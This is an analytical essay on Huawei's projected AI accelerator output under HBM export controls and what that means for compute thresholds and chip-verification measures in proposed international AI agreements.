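Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power, so Huawei's total is about 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. A perfect gate would have cut the 3.8 percent to 2.2 percent.

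By this measure, the fifth premise holds by a wide margin with or without the gate. A government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead could be satisfied with a 25-fold lead.

The comparison is much less useful to an arms-control inspector. Under a foundry mandate, Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would carry features that could stop their owners from training a model beyond an agreed limit. A developer with uncertified accelerators would need only enough computing power to exceed that limit, and would not have to match Nvidia's output.

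*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues in its commentary that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. It uses this to explain why governments would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

### Limits in proposed agreements

Most proposed limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four would make training illegal above a set number of operations.

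The draft treaty sets the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about three times as many. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of technical caps, chip tracking and regulation to prevent dangerous training runs, with a limit of 10²⁵. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives 10²⁷ in an example of how the United States might begin a halt, and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, has the same figure.

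The table shows how many Ascend 950s a developer would need to reach each limit in 90 days if the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak FP8 rate. The last column compares that number with the 990,000 accelerators that a perfect gate would have left Huawei in 2026.

| Proposal | Limit on one training run | Ascend 950s needed | Share of the 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 430 | 0.04% |
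| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 0.4% |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 430,000 | 43% |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 430,000 | 43% |

The computing power that would still get through exceeds every limit. A somewhat tighter restriction on memory could matter at the 10²⁷ limit, because a developer would already have to gather nearly half of Huawei's yearly output for one run. At the 10²⁴ limit, the restriction would have to stop all but a few hundred accelerators, and every version of it would let through far more.

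Some proposals also limit the combined speed of a group of chips, because a developer can do harm by running a finished model as well as by training a new one. *A Narrow Path* would ban any group above 10¹⁹ operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* sets its limit at 10²⁰. At their peak FP8 rates, 10,000 Ascend 950s reach the 10¹⁹ limit and 100,000 reach the 10²⁰ limit.

The draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. A cluster would need 32 Ascend 950PRs to exceed the computing limit but only 11 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, because each has 128 gigabytes. The cheap memory that lets Huawei avoid controls on HBM supply would therefore subject smaller clusters of its accelerators to monitoring, if inspectors could find them.

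### A training run on 100,000 Ascend 950PRs

None of the four proposals sets its ban at 10²⁶ operations, but a run of that size would exceed the two lower limits. It would also use more than 30 times as much computing as DeepSeek-V3. The time it takes is:

time = operations ÷ (accelerators × peak rate × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that the accelerators achieve. At 30 percent utilisation, 100,000 Ascend 950PRs, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second, would complete the run in about 39 days. The run would use 13 percent of the 950PRs that Huawei plans to produce in 2026.

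The draft treaty would count all 10²⁶ operations, even though 8-bit arithmetic is less precise than 16-bit. It would count the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not get under the limit by changing formats.

Utilisation of 30 percent is a cautious figure for good hardware and software. The draft treaty assumes 50 percent for H100s and calls this realistic but optimistic. Reducing that by the shortfall DeepSeek's researchers found in the 910C gives 38 percent. But utilisation could be much lower on a new accelerator. The run would take 77 days at 15 percent, or 116 days at 10 percent.

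Slow links can reduce utilisation. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds, and each accelerator must then exchange 100 gigabytes of data before it can continue.

| Data rate per accelerator | Extra time per step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB/s | 0.1 s | 39 days |
| 159 GB/s | 0.6 s | 41 days |
| 25 GB/s | 4 s | 54 days |

The two highest rates are for Huawei's largest system and for four directly connected 950PR cards. The lowest is an assumed rate for a network that joins many such groups. A run on 100,000 accelerators would need that kind of network, because Huawei's largest system holds fewer than 10,000.

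The top rate is also hard to sustain within one system. Epoch AI says Huawei's design links 64 accelerators in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Each accelerator can send data into this network at 1,000 gigabytes per second, but data for a distant accelerator passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate the rate between distant accelerators.

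Programmers can hide much of the delay by sending some data while the accelerators are still calculating. How well they do this depends on the software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. A SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI shows how much software can matter. Two programs ran a model on the same Nvidia hardware, and one produced 9,228 tokens per second on each processor while the other produced 1,920.

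Bad software can also stop a run altogether, as DeepSeek's failed attempt on earlier Ascends showed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes the 950PR as primarily an inference chip, meant for running finished models, and the 950DT as the version for training. A developer might therefore prefer 950DTs, which have the same peak rate. If CXMT does supply enough HBM for 240,000 of them, they could finish the run in 16 days at the same utilisation.

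So 39 days could easily become two or three months. That would inconvenience the developer, but the run would still break the agreement.

### The outlook for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's forecasts for later years exclude foreign HBM, so they show roughly how much computing power would get through if all foreign HBM were blocked. They also exclude accelerators without HBM, so they underestimate the total.

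| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | About 1 million | 12–18 million |
| Nvidia | 23 million | Nearly 100 million | No estimate |
| Huawei's share | 0.5% | 1% | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| Time for 10²⁷ operations on one year's output | 160 days | 20 days | 1–2 days |

The first two rows are in H100-equivalents, and the last row is a separate calculation, again at 30 percent of the peak FP8 rate.

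Huawei passes the relative test in 2028 by a wide margin. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth, with 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total.

In the same forecast, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM still grows eightfold in absolute terms over two years. Accelerators without HBM could nearly double the 2028 figure. If Huawei made 750,000 of them that year, the same number it plans to make in 2026, and each was twice as fast as today's 950PR, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

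The 2030 column is much less certain. It uses Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese HBM production and assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, for which the company has published no specifications. Epoch AI treats the result as one scenario, not an estimate.

Epoch AI also tried the opposite case, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply. Huawei's output would then rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. Stan reports a price of $4,000 per unit for HBM3E in China. At that price, with 24 gigabytes per unit, the memory would cost over $400 billion.

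Huawei's plans have changed since it published the roadmap that Epoch AI used. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that when the company brought the Ascend 960DT forward, it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch doesn't necessarily mean more computing power. ServerNews lists 288 gigabytes of HBM for the 960DT, three times as much as the smaller 950DT has. If the 960DT is twice as fast, a given supply of HBM will produce a third fewer H100-equivalents. Huawei would then need foreign memory even more in 2027, and a working gate would hurt it more.

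### Why the limit shifts from memory to logic

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei's output from Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | Nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

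The first factor shrinks because CXMT is increasing HBM production quickly from a very low base. The second grows because Nvidia is adding much more computing power to each package without increasing memory at the same rate. Epoch AI's median guess for Nvidia's main product in 2028 is 38 PFLOP/s at FP4 with 256 gigabytes of memory, or about 150 trillion operations per second per gigabyte. The full version of the Ascend 950DT performs about 14 trillion per second per gigabyte.

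Huawei will struggle to follow because SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Larger dies are expensive on a process with many defects. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same calculation, about 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's would work and 35 percent of dies the size of the 950's, which helps explain why Huawei made its dies smaller. Stacking logic dies would save space, but no Ascend chip is due to use stacking before 2030.

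Epoch AI still expects HBM to limit the number of Ascends in 2028, so withholding it would continue to have some effect. But Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory. SMIC's wafer capacity might then become the limit, and that depends on lithography machines and other tools that an HBM gate does not cover.

### What slower growth buys

The best argument for restricting HBM is that it has kept Huawei from building many more accelerators. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the advanced logic dies available to it. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 880,000 that Epoch AI now expects. By this estimate, the existing controls have kept about 3 million H100-equivalents out of China's supply in one year, despite the stockpile and the smuggling. That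 is eight times the additional amount that a perfect gate would have kept out.

The figure of 5 million may be too high, because it depends on a forecast of SMIC's capacity and yields and on packaging plants keeping up. Even half as many accelerators would have been more than twice Huawei's current output in H100-equivalents.

A smaller stock gives governments time to prepare. The draft treaty's commentary estimates that chip security mechanisms that can resist covert attacks by states need another two to five years of development. If SMIC stayed outside an agreement for three years and then joined, inspectors would have to find and register about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the 2026 production rate, but 12 million at the rate Patel and colleagues thought possible with unlimited memory. Accelerators also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so those that Huawei cannot build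 now will never be part of the stock inspectors must find.

Scarcity could also help the negotiations. China has asked for looser HBM controls, and under a gate it could get the memory by certifying its accelerators. The draft treaty relies on a similar incentive, since only its members could make and own AI chips without provoking a response from the others.

Better algorithms reduce the value of this time, however. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, six months of progress would cancel the difference between 880,000 H100-equivalents and the 500,000 that a perfect gate would leave. The larger difference, between 4 million and 880,000, would take about 16 months to cancel. The draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason, and an HBM gate would gain more time with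 such a restriction than without it.

### What inspectors would still have to find

The same 500,000 H100-equivalents can be used to argue against relying on HBM supply as a check. They would come from a fab that inspectors could not enter, and three-quarters of that computing power would be in accelerators without HBM, which counting HBM stacks would not detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards, but governments could not do this with SMIC's output. They would have to search for secret data centres instead, which is harder.

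Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s. A state that tried might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres that use Huawei's accelerators are a little easier to find because the chips use more power for the same work. Matching 10,000 H100s takes about 20,000 Ascend 950PRs, which can draw 12 megawatts before cooling.

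But a site of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in 19 days, and the 500,000 H100-equivalents would fill 50 such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. Governments might therefore have to monitor sites too small to attract attention individually.

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner. If China hid every AI chip that Huawei could still make in 2026 under a perfect gate, that number would double.

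How much a gate helps depends on where the agreement sets its limit. To perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, a developer would need 430,000 Ascend 950PRs drawing about 260 megawatts before cooling. A gate would make it harder to collect that many, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting them. Performing 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take only 430, which would fit in two or three shipping containers.
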